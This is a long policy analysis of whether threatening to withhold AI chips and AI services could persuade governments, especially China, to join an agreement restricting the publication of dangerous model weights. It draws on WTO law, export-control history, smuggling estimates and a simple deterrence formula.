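Governments may have promised foreign companies more access to their markets than they realise. When the United States banned foreign companies from offering online gambling to Americans, Antigua and Barbuda complained to the WTO. In 2005 its judges found that the United States had promised to open this market without meaning to. They accepted that protecting public morals could justify a ban, but the United States had not shown that it applied the same rule to American companies taking remote bets on horse races. Most WTO members made their promises on services in the 1990s, and it is not always clear how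 those promises apply to a general-purpose AI model.

If members of an AI agreement let their own companies sell a certain kind of model, they could hardly ban the same kind from outsiders in the name of safety. Members of the Montreal Protocol were giving up CFCs themselves, and they could also cite the GATT exception for conserving natural resources. The GATS has no such exception, so members of an AI agreement would have to argue that their restrictions were necessary to protect life, health or public order.

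Parties to an AI agreement might justify trade restrictions on national security grounds. The IPU, an organisation of national parliaments, notes in a discussion of trade controls on AI chips that WTO members can invoke security exceptions such as Article XXI of the GATT. That article and a similar clause in the GATS let a government do what it considers necessary to protect its essential security interests, but only in certain circumstances, such as when the trade supplies armed forces or during an "emergency in international relations".

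In 2019 a WTO panel ruled that governments cannot decide entirely for themselves whether such an emergency exists. In 2022 panels rejected an American claim that a worldwide surplus of steel and aluminium was such an emergency. The United States appealed to a WTO body that had no judges, so the rulings did not take effect. A government that lost a case over AI chips could block the ruling in the same way.

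The security argument is strongest for chips that could train a model capable of cyberattacks or military planning, and much weaker for the wider trade that Trager and colleagues would restrict. A government would struggle to show that a foreign translation app, or a chair designed with a foreign model, threatened its essential security.

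## Who could make the threat, and how much would it hurt?

The United States could enforce most of a ban on AI chips by itself. Together with Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea, it could cut off almost all of the world's supply, and most countries would have nowhere else to buy chips. China is better protected because it makes some chips, smuggles or rents others, and can retaliate. American export controls have slowed Chinese developers since 2022 without stopping them. None of the AI agreements that governments were discussing in late 2026 has an announced trade clause.

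### Who controls the supply

Making and using an AI chip takes several steps, and companies from a handful of countries dominate each one.

| Step | Leading companies | Home | Position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia | United States | Up to two-thirds of installed AI computing power |
| Manufacture | TSMC | Taiwan | Almost every leading AI chip |
| Machines that print the finest circuits | ASML | Netherlands | The only supplier |
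| Other chipmaking machines | Applied Materials, Lam Research, KLA, Tokyo Electron | United States and Japan | With ASML, the five largest equipment makers |
| High-bandwidth memory | Samsung, SK Hynix | South Korea | Their memory was in Huawei's leading chip of 2025 |
| Large data centres | Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle | United States | 71% of AI computing power at the end of 2025 |

Nvidia's share comes from Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026), TSMC's from Stanford HAI (2026), and the equipment ranking from TechInsights' *Top IC Manufacturing Equipment Suppliers in 2025*. The research group Epoch AI estimated who owns the computing power.

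TSMC earned 72.5 per cent of the world's contract chipmaking revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That share covers chips of every kind, including those in phones, so it understates the world's dependence on Taiwan for AI chips. China's largest contract chipmaker, SMIC, had 5.4 per cent, according to 蘇's *台積越吃越多！全球晶圓代工產值創新高 市占72.5%稱王* (2026).

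The United States can restrict chips made abroad because it claims authority over foreign goods produced with American technology, including TSMC's AI chips. For chipmaking machines, it has relied on other governments. According to the American Action Forum, the United States has worked with the Netherlands and Japan since 2022 to keep the most important machines out of China.

The chips are also concentrated in a few countries. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates from customs records that 72 per cent of the AI computing power added since 2022 went to the United States and about 10 per cent to China, including the chips China made itself, which leaves about 18 per cent for all other countries. *Sovereign by necessity?* puts the two countries' combined share at about 90 per cent, perhaps because it counts computers by who controls them.

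A ban on chips and AI services would be a severe threat to countries such as Brazil or Malaysia, unless China supplied them instead. These countries could not easily replace what they lost, because the cost of developing a leading model rises by a factor of 2 to 3.5 every year.

### American controls on China

The closest thing to a real test is the American effort to keep advanced chips from China, although the United States designed it to slow a rival rather than to bring a country into a treaty.

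| Date | Main step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | Restrictions on sales to Huawei |
| October 2022 | Controls on sales of advanced AI chips and chipmaking equipment |
| October 2023 | Tighter limits on more chips |
| January 2025 | The "AI Diffusion Rule", a worldwide licensing system for chips and some model weights, which the next administration dropped in May |
| April 2025 | Licences for the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China; the government relented in July |
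| January 2026 | A route to licences for selling the more powerful H200 to China |
| November 2026 | Restrictions on renting chips to Chinese companies from data centres abroad |

Belize and Honduras knew what they had to do to regain their tuna trade, but the chip controls never offered China a similar way to regain its access to chips. CSIS's *Reining in the Export Control Arms Race* explains that governments traditionally adjusted export controls when a rival's behaviour, the technology or the threat changed, and did not use them as leverage in negotiations.

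Supporters of the controls often want to keep them whatever China does. Feith (2026), a former National Security Council official, told a Senate committee in June that the controls were important for preserving America's technological, economic and military advantages. On that view, lifting them in exchange for China's signature on an agreement would give up their main benefit. A government that wants to use chips to attract members must be willing to sell them to a rival that joins.

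The policy has also changed too often to make a convincing threat. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls it "inconsistent and mercurial". The administration relaxed controls on the H200 chip and put a 25 per cent tariff on it while Congress was working on tighter rules. Montreal's import ban, by contrast, had a date written into the treaty.

China Focus' essay on American trade pressure, *The Window Before the Workarounds* (2026), uses political scientist William Norris's three conditions for such pressure to succeed. The country making the threat must need the trade less than its target does, the target must have no similar supplier, and the demand must be small enough for the target to accept. The essay argues that American policy met none of these conditions, and that Beijing could never have accepted lasting American dominance in advanced technology.

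Chips come closer than most goods to meeting the second condition, and a treaty could do better than the controls on the third. Asking China to keep the weights of a few dangerous models unpublished is a much smaller demand than asking it to stay behind permanently. The controls therefore show how much harm a chip ban can do, but not whether China would make a modest concession to end one.

### The rule on renting chips

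Until November 2026, a Chinese company that could not import Nvidia's best chips could often rent them in a neighbouring country, because the Commerce Department did not treat cloud computing as an export. In January the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to bring cloud computing under export law, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

The department's new rule took effect on 19 November and applies to the chips instead of the rental. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that a seller needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo. Anyone who later resells the chips or changes their use also needs a licence.

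"Significant" means more than 12 million points on the government's scale of processing performance, or roughly 760 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Operators have to combine the totals for sites that work as one. Trager and colleagues would require licences for data centres starting at a similar threshold, 1,000 chips.

Data centres already serving Chinese companies on this scale have 90 days, until mid-February 2027, to get a licence or risk losing future supplies. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, unless the buyer is American-owned. BIS (2026), the bureau that runs the controls, says the aim is to stop companies from getting round existing limits through third countries.

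The same document formally cancelled most of the Diffusion Rule, including its export category for model weights. The US government tightened its control of chips while giving up a legal tool for controlling weights, although it had restricted Anthropic's models by other means in June.

### Early effects on Chinese developers

Moonshot, one of China's leading developers of open-weight models, usually puts out a major release about every six months. It expects that gap to grow to a year or more if it loses all overseas computing power, according to unnamed people quoted in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

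Doubling the time between Moonshot's releases from six months to a year would add only about three months to its average lag behind the leading companies, and so would not double it, if each new model came out as close to the frontier as before. This is because the average age of its newest model would rise from three months to six. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, puts the possible lag for Chinese models at up to nine months. In July the British government estimated that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in cyber capabilities.

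Another Chinese developer, Z.AI, missed its November target for releasing a model called GLM-5.5. One of the newspaper's sources said the chip restrictions could push the release into 2027. But the same source blamed part of the delay on American companies' defences against distillation (training a model on the answers of a more capable one). In the meantime, Z.AI released a smaller model, which it says performs as well as models three or four times its size.

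These reports are the best early evidence, but they come from anonymous sources a week after the rule took effect, and Moonshot's figure is a forecast. There is also a little independent evidence from rental prices. Renting one of Nvidia's B300 chips cost $7.72 an hour at the end of October and $7.19 in late November, a fall of 7 per cent, while Asian data centres were looking for American customers to replace Chinese ones. The fall could have other causes, and it is small for a rule that was supposed to remove some of the region's largest customers.

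### How many chips get through anyway

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100 chips into China by the end of 2025. The researchers are 90 per cent confident that the true figure lies between 290,000 and 1.6 million.

The researchers reached this estimate in two ways. The first began with court cases and news reports about chips, equivalent to nearly 300,000 H100s, that had gone missing on their way to legitimate buyers. They allowed for false allegations and then scaled the figure up for undetected smuggling, which gave about 530,000. The second multiplied the number of dealers inside China by the number of chips each might sell, which gave about 700,000. The greatest uncertainty is how much smuggling goes undetected. Their central guess was that investigators notice about a quarter of it, but they allowed for anything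 from 10 to 80 per cent.

In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of diverting $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips. Trade statistics also suggest a route through Malaysia. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Selling such chips is legal inside China, so American investigators can expect little help there.

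The central estimate is that smuggling supplied about a third of all the AI computing power in China, or about half as much as legal imports and domestic production combined.

A ban with this much smuggling can still hurt an economy, because offices, hospitals and factories need many chips to use AI every day. But it may not stop an individual AI project. Ten thousand H100s running at 40 per cent of their top speed could train a model on the scale of China's DeepSeek-R1 in about 12 days, going by Scher and colleagues' estimate for that model. Smugglers appear to have delivered more than sixty times that many chips.

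### China's own chips

China cannot yet make enough chips to replace those it is unable to buy. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce 1.5 million AI chips in 2026, compared with Nvidia's 5.9 million. Huawei's chips are also much weaker. Its output would equal 880,000 H100s in computing power, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million.

Even this output depends partly on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled. If Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, its output could stay at about 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028. Smuggling ten times China's own supply of that memory in 2028 would raise that share to only about 11 per cent. Printing the chips is also an obstacle, because without ASML's best machines SMIC fits about half as many transistors into the same area as TSMC does. Epoch AI does not expect Chinese replacements for those machines until after 2030.

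The Council on Foreign Relations reached a similar result from assumptions that deliberately favoured Huawei. Huawei's output still fell from 5 per cent of Nvidia's in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027, because Nvidia was improving faster. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates that a large Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has the computing power of 81,000 H100s, about 7 per cent of that of the largest American data centre.

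Huawei's sales are growing nonetheless. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that the company expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year, up from $7.5 billion. Beijing has helped by restricting imports of Nvidia's H20 after Washington allowed its sale to China again in July 2025. The threat of losing American chips is weaker against a government that already limits their import, even if its companies badly want them.

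A country that loses access to chips and responds by building its own becomes harder to threaten again, whereas a country that responded to losing CFCs by developing substitutes was doing what the ozone treaty's members wanted. It is therefore even more important than it was under the Montreal Protocol that the threat succeeds without anyone carrying it out.

### Are chips becoming less of a chokepoint?

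Chatham House argues that chips no longer give the United States the control over AI that its policy relies on. Smuggling is widespread and profitable. Developers can also get more from their chips through better algorithms and model designs, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did when it built a competitive model for much less than its American rivals spent. Finally, countries gain from AI by using it across their economies, and smaller models are often good enough for that.

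Stanford HAI reports, for example, that OLMo 3.1 Think, an open model with about one-ninetieth as many parameters as xAI's Grok 4, matches it on several benchmarks, largely because its developers selected its training data more carefully.

One reply is that better methods spread, so an American company with 25 times as many chips can use DeepSeek's techniques too. Another is that Chinese developers were helped not only by their own ingenuity but also by renting Nvidia chips abroad and training on American models' answers. The Business Times reports that both are now harder, and The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reports the same.

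Events since April have therefore weakened part of Chatham House's account of the problem but supported its proposed solution. It recommended adding checks on who uses powerful systems through the cloud and limits on the queries they can make. The US government and the American companies have since done roughly that.

For a treaty on weight release, however, the argument about efficiency is stronger than these replies suggest. The country with more chips can stay ahead in a race however efficient everyone becomes, but the danger from a published model depends more on what it can do than on its rank. If better methods halve the computing power needed to reach a dangerous capability, a holdout needs half as many chips to reach it, even if it remains as far behind the leader as before.

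The leverage may also fade before a treaty could use it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that chip manufacturing will not stay this concentrated, and that meters built into chips to count calculations would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to spread. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three or four years until at least 2030. Montreal's export ban began more than five years after governments concluded the Protocol. At the same pace, a chip agreement concluded in 2027 would not apply its full pressure until 2032 or 2033.

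### What the threat costs those who make it

American companies lose sales under export controls. China bought almost $18 billion worth of H20 chips between their introduction in 2024 and the April 2025 restriction, and several large American chipmakers, including Intel and Qualcomm, earned more in China than at home in 2024. The Asia Society cites a 2024 Federal Reserve Bank of New York study that found export controls impose significant costs on the companies whose technology they are meant to protect. The Asia Society also predicts that the controls will cripple America's makers of chip equipment.

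That has not happened yet. Three American companies were still among the world's five largest equipment makers in 2025, in a market that grew by $15.6 billion that year. AI chips have been so scarce that a supplier that can't sell to China can usually find another buyer, and TSMC's most advanced production lines were running at full capacity in mid-2026. Carrying out the threat during a shortage would therefore lose suppliers few sales. They would lose far more if demand for AI fell, which would make the threat less believable.

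Countries that neither make the threat nor are targeted by it also bear some of the cost. Data centres in Malaysia and Singapore that served Chinese customers now have to replace those customers or apply for licences.

American businesses also rely on Chinese models. The Republican chairs of two House committees reported on 20 November that both startups and large companies were adopting Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, adaptable and good. The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026) names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The chairs called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years.

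If China stayed outside an AI agreement and the members banned its models, companies using those models would have to pay to replace them and would probably lobby against the ban. China could not take back the models they had already downloaded, but it could stop supplying newer ones.

### How China could retaliate

China has already shown that it can respond with trade restrictions of its own. In 2025 it restricted exports of rare earths, a group of metals used in many electronic products. China Focus puts China's share of world supply at about 70 per cent. In Barrett and Dannenberg's linked game, an outsider can only raise its tariffs, but China could withhold materials that the members' chip and electronics industries need.

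On 16 October 2026 China also proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, some of which involve models, agents and large computing systems. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not foreigners' use of them through websites, apps or programming interfaces. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licences.

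China published the draft a month before the American rule on renting chips, and its commerce ministry said that one aim was to prevent misuse, so the draft is not purely retaliation. But it would give Beijing a ready legal way to withhold AI from countries that withheld chips from China.

China would probably suffer more than America from a full break between their economies. Epoch AI modelled the effects of a crisis over Taiwan and of the two economies separating, and estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed as America's to disruptions in semiconductor supply. This partly meets the first of Norris's conditions. The estimate does not cover losses from rare earths or other goods, and both governments would be relying on factories in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory.

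The threat may also encourage the spread of open-weight models, which an agreement would limit. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* argues that the shortage of chips pushed Chinese developers towards open collaboration, because they could build on one another's published models instead of each training from scratch. Hugging Face hosts open models, so it has an interest in this explanation, and Chinese companies also had commercial reasons to publish. Customers may turn to open models too. After the American directive of June 2026 cut allies off from Anthropic's best models, *Sovereign by necessity?* advised smaller countries to keep open-weight models as a hedge.

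### What could replace two-thirds of consumption?

The Montreal Protocol's threshold measured demand for CFCs. A chip ban works by cutting off supply, so its threshold should measure how much of the supply the members control. An agreement on model weights also needs the countries whose developers might publish them, and not all of those countries supply chips.

| Possible test: members account for two-thirds of … | Possible without the United States? | Possible without China? |
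|---|---|---|
| AI computing power, by location | No | Yes |
| Advanced AI chips, by the designer's home | No | Yes |
| Advanced AI chips, by place of manufacture | Yes, if Taiwan takes part | Yes, if Taiwan takes part |
| Developers of the most capable open-weight models | Probably | Probably not |

The United States has 72 per cent of the computing power, so it could meet the first test alone, and other countries could not meet it without the United States. China's 10 per cent would make no difference to the result. China's membership would be necessary only if the threshold were above 90 per cent, and then any other group of countries with a tenth of the total could also block the treaty.

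Computing power is also hard to measure. Montreal's negotiators used 1986 consumption figures for a treaty that took effect in 1989. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3-fold each year since 2022. At that rate, a three-year-old figure would be about a thirty-sixth of the current total. A country with hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips is also unlikely to declare them.

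A test based on manufacture would depend on Taiwan, which could not become a party to the Montreal Protocol. Taiwan belongs to the World Trade Organization as a separate customs territory, so treaty drafters have a precedent for including it, but China would probably object.

Under the manufacturing test, a group without the United States could also have leverage. The middle powers in Eva B. and colleagues' plan would have at most about 18 per cent of the world's AI computing power, but if they included the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan, they could halt production of new chips for everybody. The United States could do the same by withholding its designs and machines, so continued production depends on both sides.

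Even if members met any of the supply tests without China, its absence would still leave too large a gap. China has few chips to spare, because its own developers are short of them. Yet one project on the scale of DeepSeek-R1 would need only about 1 per cent of Huawei's 2026 output for a couple of weeks. China could therefore supply a single holdout while taking few chips from its own developers, though it could not supply a whole bloc.

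An agreement could follow Montreal in setting two conditions for taking effect, one for control of the chip supply and another for the countries where leading open-weight developers are based. The second would in practice give China a veto. The 1996 nuclear test ban treaty, which 44 listed states must all ratify, has never taken effect.

The alternative is to begin without China and use the chip supply to bring it in later. Amodei has proposed something similar, a coalition of democracies that would share chips among its members and restrict its adversaries' access. Ryan (2026), in *The Limits of a Coalition of Democracies*, objects that such a group could not inspect the places where many of the risks are, and that countries are less likely to obey rules they had no part in writing. He points out that the treaties of the nuclear age included rivals. His objection is strongest against a permanently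 closed coalition, and weaker if the coalition publishes its conditions and supplies chips to any country that meets them.

### Trade clauses in current diplomacy

Talks between the United States and China, the two countries that matter most, have not got as far as setting conditions for trade. In September 2026 the United States announced an AI dialogue with China and a channel for reporting incidents. When Presidents Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details. The US treasury secretary said they had also agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of this in any written statement from the talks. The United States also introduced its rule on renting chips in November. Neither government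 has publicly offered to trade access to chips for limits on models.

The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, asked governments on 23 November to agree within a year on a global framework for managing AI risks. Al Jazeera's *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year* (2026) reports that he wants the framework backed by independent oversight, but mentions no penalty for countries that stay out.

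The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security contains nothing that a trade measure could enforce. Six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies signed it on 9 November, but neither the United States nor China did. It promises outside testing of AI systems "where appropriate" and shared warnings about serious incidents. According to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026), the call sets no deadlines or common limits on risk.

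Britain's proposed Manchester Compact is at an earlier stage. The prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced on 30 November that Britain would pursue it during its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), from his office, says the compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use, but does not list trade. The G20 would still be a natural place to discuss chips. Its members include the United States, China, Japan, South Korea and the European Union, to which the Netherlands belongs, so Taiwan is the only part of the supply chain without a seat.

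## Would the threat stop anyone from publishing model weights?

A threat to withhold chips and AI services could persuade a government to prevent the release of a dangerous model's weights if the government had a lot of trade to lose, could control its developers and expected to keep the trade by complying. Brazil or Malaysia might meet those conditions if a developer there ever built such a model. China meets them less well, because it can replace some of the trade and has already lost much of the rest. The threat would not deter a person from publishing stolen weights anonymously.

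### Denying chips and deterring a release

Withholding chips works by denial when it makes a country's next powerful model slower and more expensive to build, whether or not anyone there means to publish it. It works by deterrence when it influences the decision to publish. To deter publication, the members tell a government that its chip supply will continue if its developers hold a model back and stop if they publish it.

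Withholding chips cannot prevent the release of an existing model, because training a model takes thousands of chips but publishing it takes only an internet connection. Commey (2026) points out in *Who Does Withholding Delay?* that American chip controls may slow the training of future Chinese models but cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained.

Denial can also conflict with deterrence. Denial works best if members never sell the chips, but the threat of a cutoff can deter a country only if members supply it while it behaves well. That country could use the chips to train a more dangerous model. Renting it computers is safer than selling it chips, because a member can end a rental at any time.

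### When would the loss outweigh the gain?

Suppose a government has to decide whether to let a developer publish a model. The threat deters the release if

p(1 − r)LT > G

where

- G is the gain from the release
- L is the yearly value of the trade that the members would withhold
- T is the number of years they would withhold it
- p is the chance that they really would
- r is the share of the trade that the country could replace from elsewhere

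In an invented example, a country gains 10 from publishing a model's weights and risks losing trade worth 4 a year for five years, or 20 in total. If the chance of losing the trade is 90 per cent and the country can replace none of it, the expected loss is 18 and the government holds the model back. If the country can replace half of it through another supplier or smugglers, the expected loss falls to 9 and the government allows the release. The threat stops working once the country can replace about 44 per cent of the trade.

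| Case | Expected loss | More than the gain of 10? |
|---|---|---|
| 90% chance of losing the trade for five years, none replaceable | 18 | Yes |
| The country can replace half | 9 | No |
| The chance of losing the trade is only 40% | 8 | No |
| The members restore the trade after two years | 7.2 | No |
| The country can replace half, but the trade is worth twice as much | 18 | Yes |

The factors are multiplied together, so a low value for any one of them can make an otherwise severe threat ineffective. Governments may also care less about losses that are years away. At a discount rate of 10 per cent a year, the loss of 18 shrinks to about 14.

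### A country that expects to lose the trade anyway

The formula assumes that a country is sure to keep its trade if it holds its model back. If it might lose that trade anyway, it loses less by publishing. Suppose there is a 60 per cent chance that the members will cut the country off even if it holds the model back, and publishing raises that chance to 90 per cent. The expected extra loss from publishing is then 30 per cent of 20, or 6, which is too small to deter it.

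A threat to withhold chips gives a country no reason to hold back a model if it doesn't have those chips and doesn't expect to get them. China is in roughly this position, because Washington has never told it how to get the chip controls lifted. China does still have something to lose, including its access to H200 chips.

Barrett found Montreal's threat believable because the members wanted to prevent leakage and so had their own reason to carry it out. Members of an AI agreement would also have a reason, since a rival with fewer chips builds weaker models, but that reason applies equally to a rival that publishes no weights. The more the members want to keep chips from a country, the more it will believe their threat, but it will also be less likely to trust them to keep selling if it complies. The ozone treaty's members had much less reason to cut off an outsider that complied, and they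 exempted one, Colombia, from the bans.

To regain leverage over such a country, the members would first have to restore some of the trade, or at least publicly commit to restoring it on stated terms.

### What a country and its developers gain by publishing

China's government has reasons to like open weights besides its shortage of computing power. Cheung and Wang (2026) explain in *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* that publishing a model lets Chinese chipmakers tune their products to it. Free models also win China influence in poorer countries, 29 of which became founding members of its new World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2026.

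Chinese companies also have commercial reasons to publish weights. Zhipu, also known as Z.AI, kept its best model closed in 2024 and changed its mind after DeepSeek published R1. One of its directors told an interviewer that an open release makes a company famous and that paying customers follow. He added that a Chinese company had to be open to enter the American market, because people there "just don't accept your API", meaning a service the company hosts itself. Commey observes that a developer may also publish to undercut a competitor or set a technical standard, while other people are harmed by any misuse.

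A chip ban might make publishing weights more attractive. Scientific American's *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* reports the argument that a company without enough hardware to serve every user can still spread its influence by letting others run its model. If so, the members' ban would increase the gain from publishing that it is meant to outweigh. Takshashila Institution's *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?* (2026) disputes this explanation, citing overcapacity in Chinese computing. It puts more weight on prestige and the wish to undermine American companies that charge for access.

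Companies do not always gain much from publishing weights. ByteDance keeps its Doubao models closed. Alibaba has published most of its Qwen family but sold access to Qwen 3 Max without releasing the weights, and according to Chinese media its engineers and managers disagreed in January 2026 about whether to publish in full. A modest trade threat could be enough to stop a company this divided from publishing.

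The members could encourage Chinese companies to keep their most dangerous models closed by admitting hosted services from those that do. A ban on all Chinese AI would instead encourage companies to publish their weights, because a company that can't sell a hosted service abroad has less revenue to lose there by publishing.

### Punishing a release after it has happened

Damage to the ozone layer builds up year by year. If a country would have emitted CFCs for 40 years and joins the treaty after five, its membership still prevents seven-eighths of those emissions. A trade ban is therefore worth having even if a government takes years to give in to it. But if a government joins an AI agreement the day after a developer in its country publishes a model's weights, it cannot get them back.

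The harm from a published model continues after the day of its release. It may shrink as defenders repair the weaknesses the model can find, and the model will eventually be out of date. But the country that released it can do little to speed up either process, so a penalty imposed afterwards protects people only against that country's next model.

Once the members have imposed a ban, they also have little left to threaten. Suppose they respond to a release with a five-year ban, and the developer finishes another model six months later. If the ban ends on a fixed date, publishing the second model causes the country no further loss. If every release restarts the five years, publishing the second model extends the ban by six months, for an expected loss of 1.8 compared with a gain of 10.

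The members could instead offer to lift the ban at once if the country holds the second model back, which would give it a good reason to comply. But a government that foresees this offer will expect to lose only six months of trade for its first release, so the threat won't deter that release. A long ban that compliance can't shorten would be better at preventing the first release, but would give the country less reason to hold back the next.

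The members could avoid this choice by withholding the trade in stages, half after one release and half after another. Given a 90 per cent chance of losing it, each half would have to be worth more than 11 to deter a release on its own. The whole trade in the example is worth 20, so each half is worth only 10, which is too little. Two threats in a row would work only against a country whose trade was worth more than 22.

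The tuna commission did not have this problem. Belize and Honduras were breaking its rules season after season, so lifting the ban in return for better behaviour spared fish their boats would otherwise have caught.

### How many holdouts an agreement can tolerate

An agreement on weight release could work without countries that have no capable developer, much as the Montreal Protocol could work without countries that used few CFCs. But it would not work if the threat failed against many of the other non-parties.

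Suppose that ten outside countries each have one developer able to build a dangerous model, and that the threat has a 90 per cent chance of deterring each of them. If they decide independently, the chance that none of the ten publishes is only 35 per cent. With three such countries, it would be 73 per cent. If the problem were CFCs and the ten countries were the same size, the members could expect the same threat to prevent nine-tenths of the harm.

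A holdout might also break up the agreement. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state leave a treaty, under narrow conditions, after an unforeseen fundamental change. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) considers an agreement among China and the NATO countries to limit the computing power used for training. He thinks a likely example is a non-member gaining a realistic chance of building more advanced AI than the members have. He recommends letting members leave at four months' notice, partly because the fastest construction of a leading data centre has taken about that long. If an outsider published a model stronger than the members were allowed to build, the members would fall behind everyone who downloaded it, and some would probably want to leave.

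One release does less damage if similar models are already public. Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120B in August 2025, it tested the model on practical knowledge that could help someone make a biological weapon. According to *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026), the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below OpenAI's best closed model, but open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. A holdout that published another similar model would have added little danger. The threat matters most for the first release of each new dangerous capability. After that release, the members would do better to save the threat for the next capability.

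### Downloads, hosting and commercial use

Customs officers could stop CFCs at a port, but they don't control the networks that carry a free download, and the person downloading it makes no payment.

Commercial use is easier to prevent. A member could forbid its cloud companies from hosting a model that a foreign developer published in defiance of the agreement, and forbid other businesses from building products on it. After Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July 2026, *Moonshot's Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026) reported a debate in Silicon Valley about banning Chinese open models. Cheung and Wang describe proposals in Washington to ban models by country of origin or make companies label them.

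A ban on commercial use would do little to stop criminals, who could run private copies. It could still help deter the release by reducing the developer's gain. When the country in the example could replace half of the withheld trade, its expected loss was 9 and its gain was 10. If closing the members' markets to the published model cut that gain to 8, the expected loss would again exceed the gain, and the threat would work.

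The same ban would hurt businesses in member countries because they already rely heavily on Chinese open models. A rule covering only models that are published after the agreement and exceed an agreed level of danger would hurt them much less than a ban based on country of origin.

### Can a government control its developers?

Trade measures put pressure on governments, but a company or an individual may control whether model weights are published. Suppose a release would cost a country 18 and earn its developer a profit of 3, and the developer would bear only 1 of the 18. The developer will publish unless its government stops it, for example with a fine of more than 2. The threat therefore works only if the government has the legal power to intervene and enough warning to use it.

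China is acquiring that power. Its draft export controls of October 2026 cover large models that meet any one of three tests, as Stan (2026), in *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use*, reports from an account linked to the state broadcaster:

- the developer used more than 10²⁶ calculations to train it
- it has more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights
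- its capabilities rank among the top ten in the world

Companies must register before exporting a listed technology. The same account announced that DeepSeek and MiniMax had registered and obtained "open-source and overseas licensing rights". So far, then, Beijing has used the procedure to approve releases. Catherine Thorbecke concludes in *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (The Straits Times, 2026) that Beijing is still allowing the release of open models but is making clear that it can stop it.

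荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, notes that the draft's exemption for already public technology covers the published versions of Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, but not the closed model ERNIE 5.0. An exemption like this could reward a company for publishing before anyone objects. DeepSeek and MiniMax registered for open-source rights, which suggests that Beijing means to decide before models are published, but this depends on the final rules.

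China's government might restrict the most dangerous releases for its own reasons. AsiaOne reports that by July officials had already talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models. At a meeting convened by China's Supreme People's Court in May, the legal scholar Chen Bing proposed that developers register basic open models, submit frontier ones to a security assessment, and in principle never publish technology central to national security. If the government adopted similar rules, it would already want much of what an agreement would require, and a modest inducement might be enough to secure the rest.

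The United States has less control over published weights. Cheung and Wang write that it has no legal tool for restricting them, and that even the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 did not restrict models with published weights. The US government would need a new law or regulation before it could promise other countries that American developers would comply.

Members could also penalize the company directly. Beijing Review's *China firmly opposes U.S. sanctions on Chinese AI companies* (2026) suggests that the United States has sanctioned some Chinese AI developers. Sanctions on a company fall on whoever decides to publish the weights, and they spare the hospitals and banks that a national chip ban would hit. They work poorly against a company with no customers, suppliers or bank accounts in member countries.

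Neither kind of penalty would work well against a thief or a disloyal employee. Barnett and Scher (2025) judge in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* that AI companies are far from being able to protect their weights against the most capable states. If stolen weights appeared online anonymously, the members might never learn whom to punish. A government that wanted a model published could arrange a leak and deny it. Uncertainty about who was responsible lowers p, the chance that the members would act.

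### Few developers can build such a model

Few companies could release a leading open-weight model. The Takshashila Institution estimates that training one in 2026 costs around $200 million, and Scher and colleagues expect frontier development to keep needing thousands of specialised chips. The members would therefore have to influence perhaps a few dozen companies, most of which want customers, investors and more chips.

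A model's size also limits who can run it after its release. Moonshot recommends at least 64 AI chips for running Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. An engineer at Zhipu told Cheung and Wang that publishing China's largest models changes little for Chinese security, because most people lack the computers to run them on a threatening scale and the United States already has better models.

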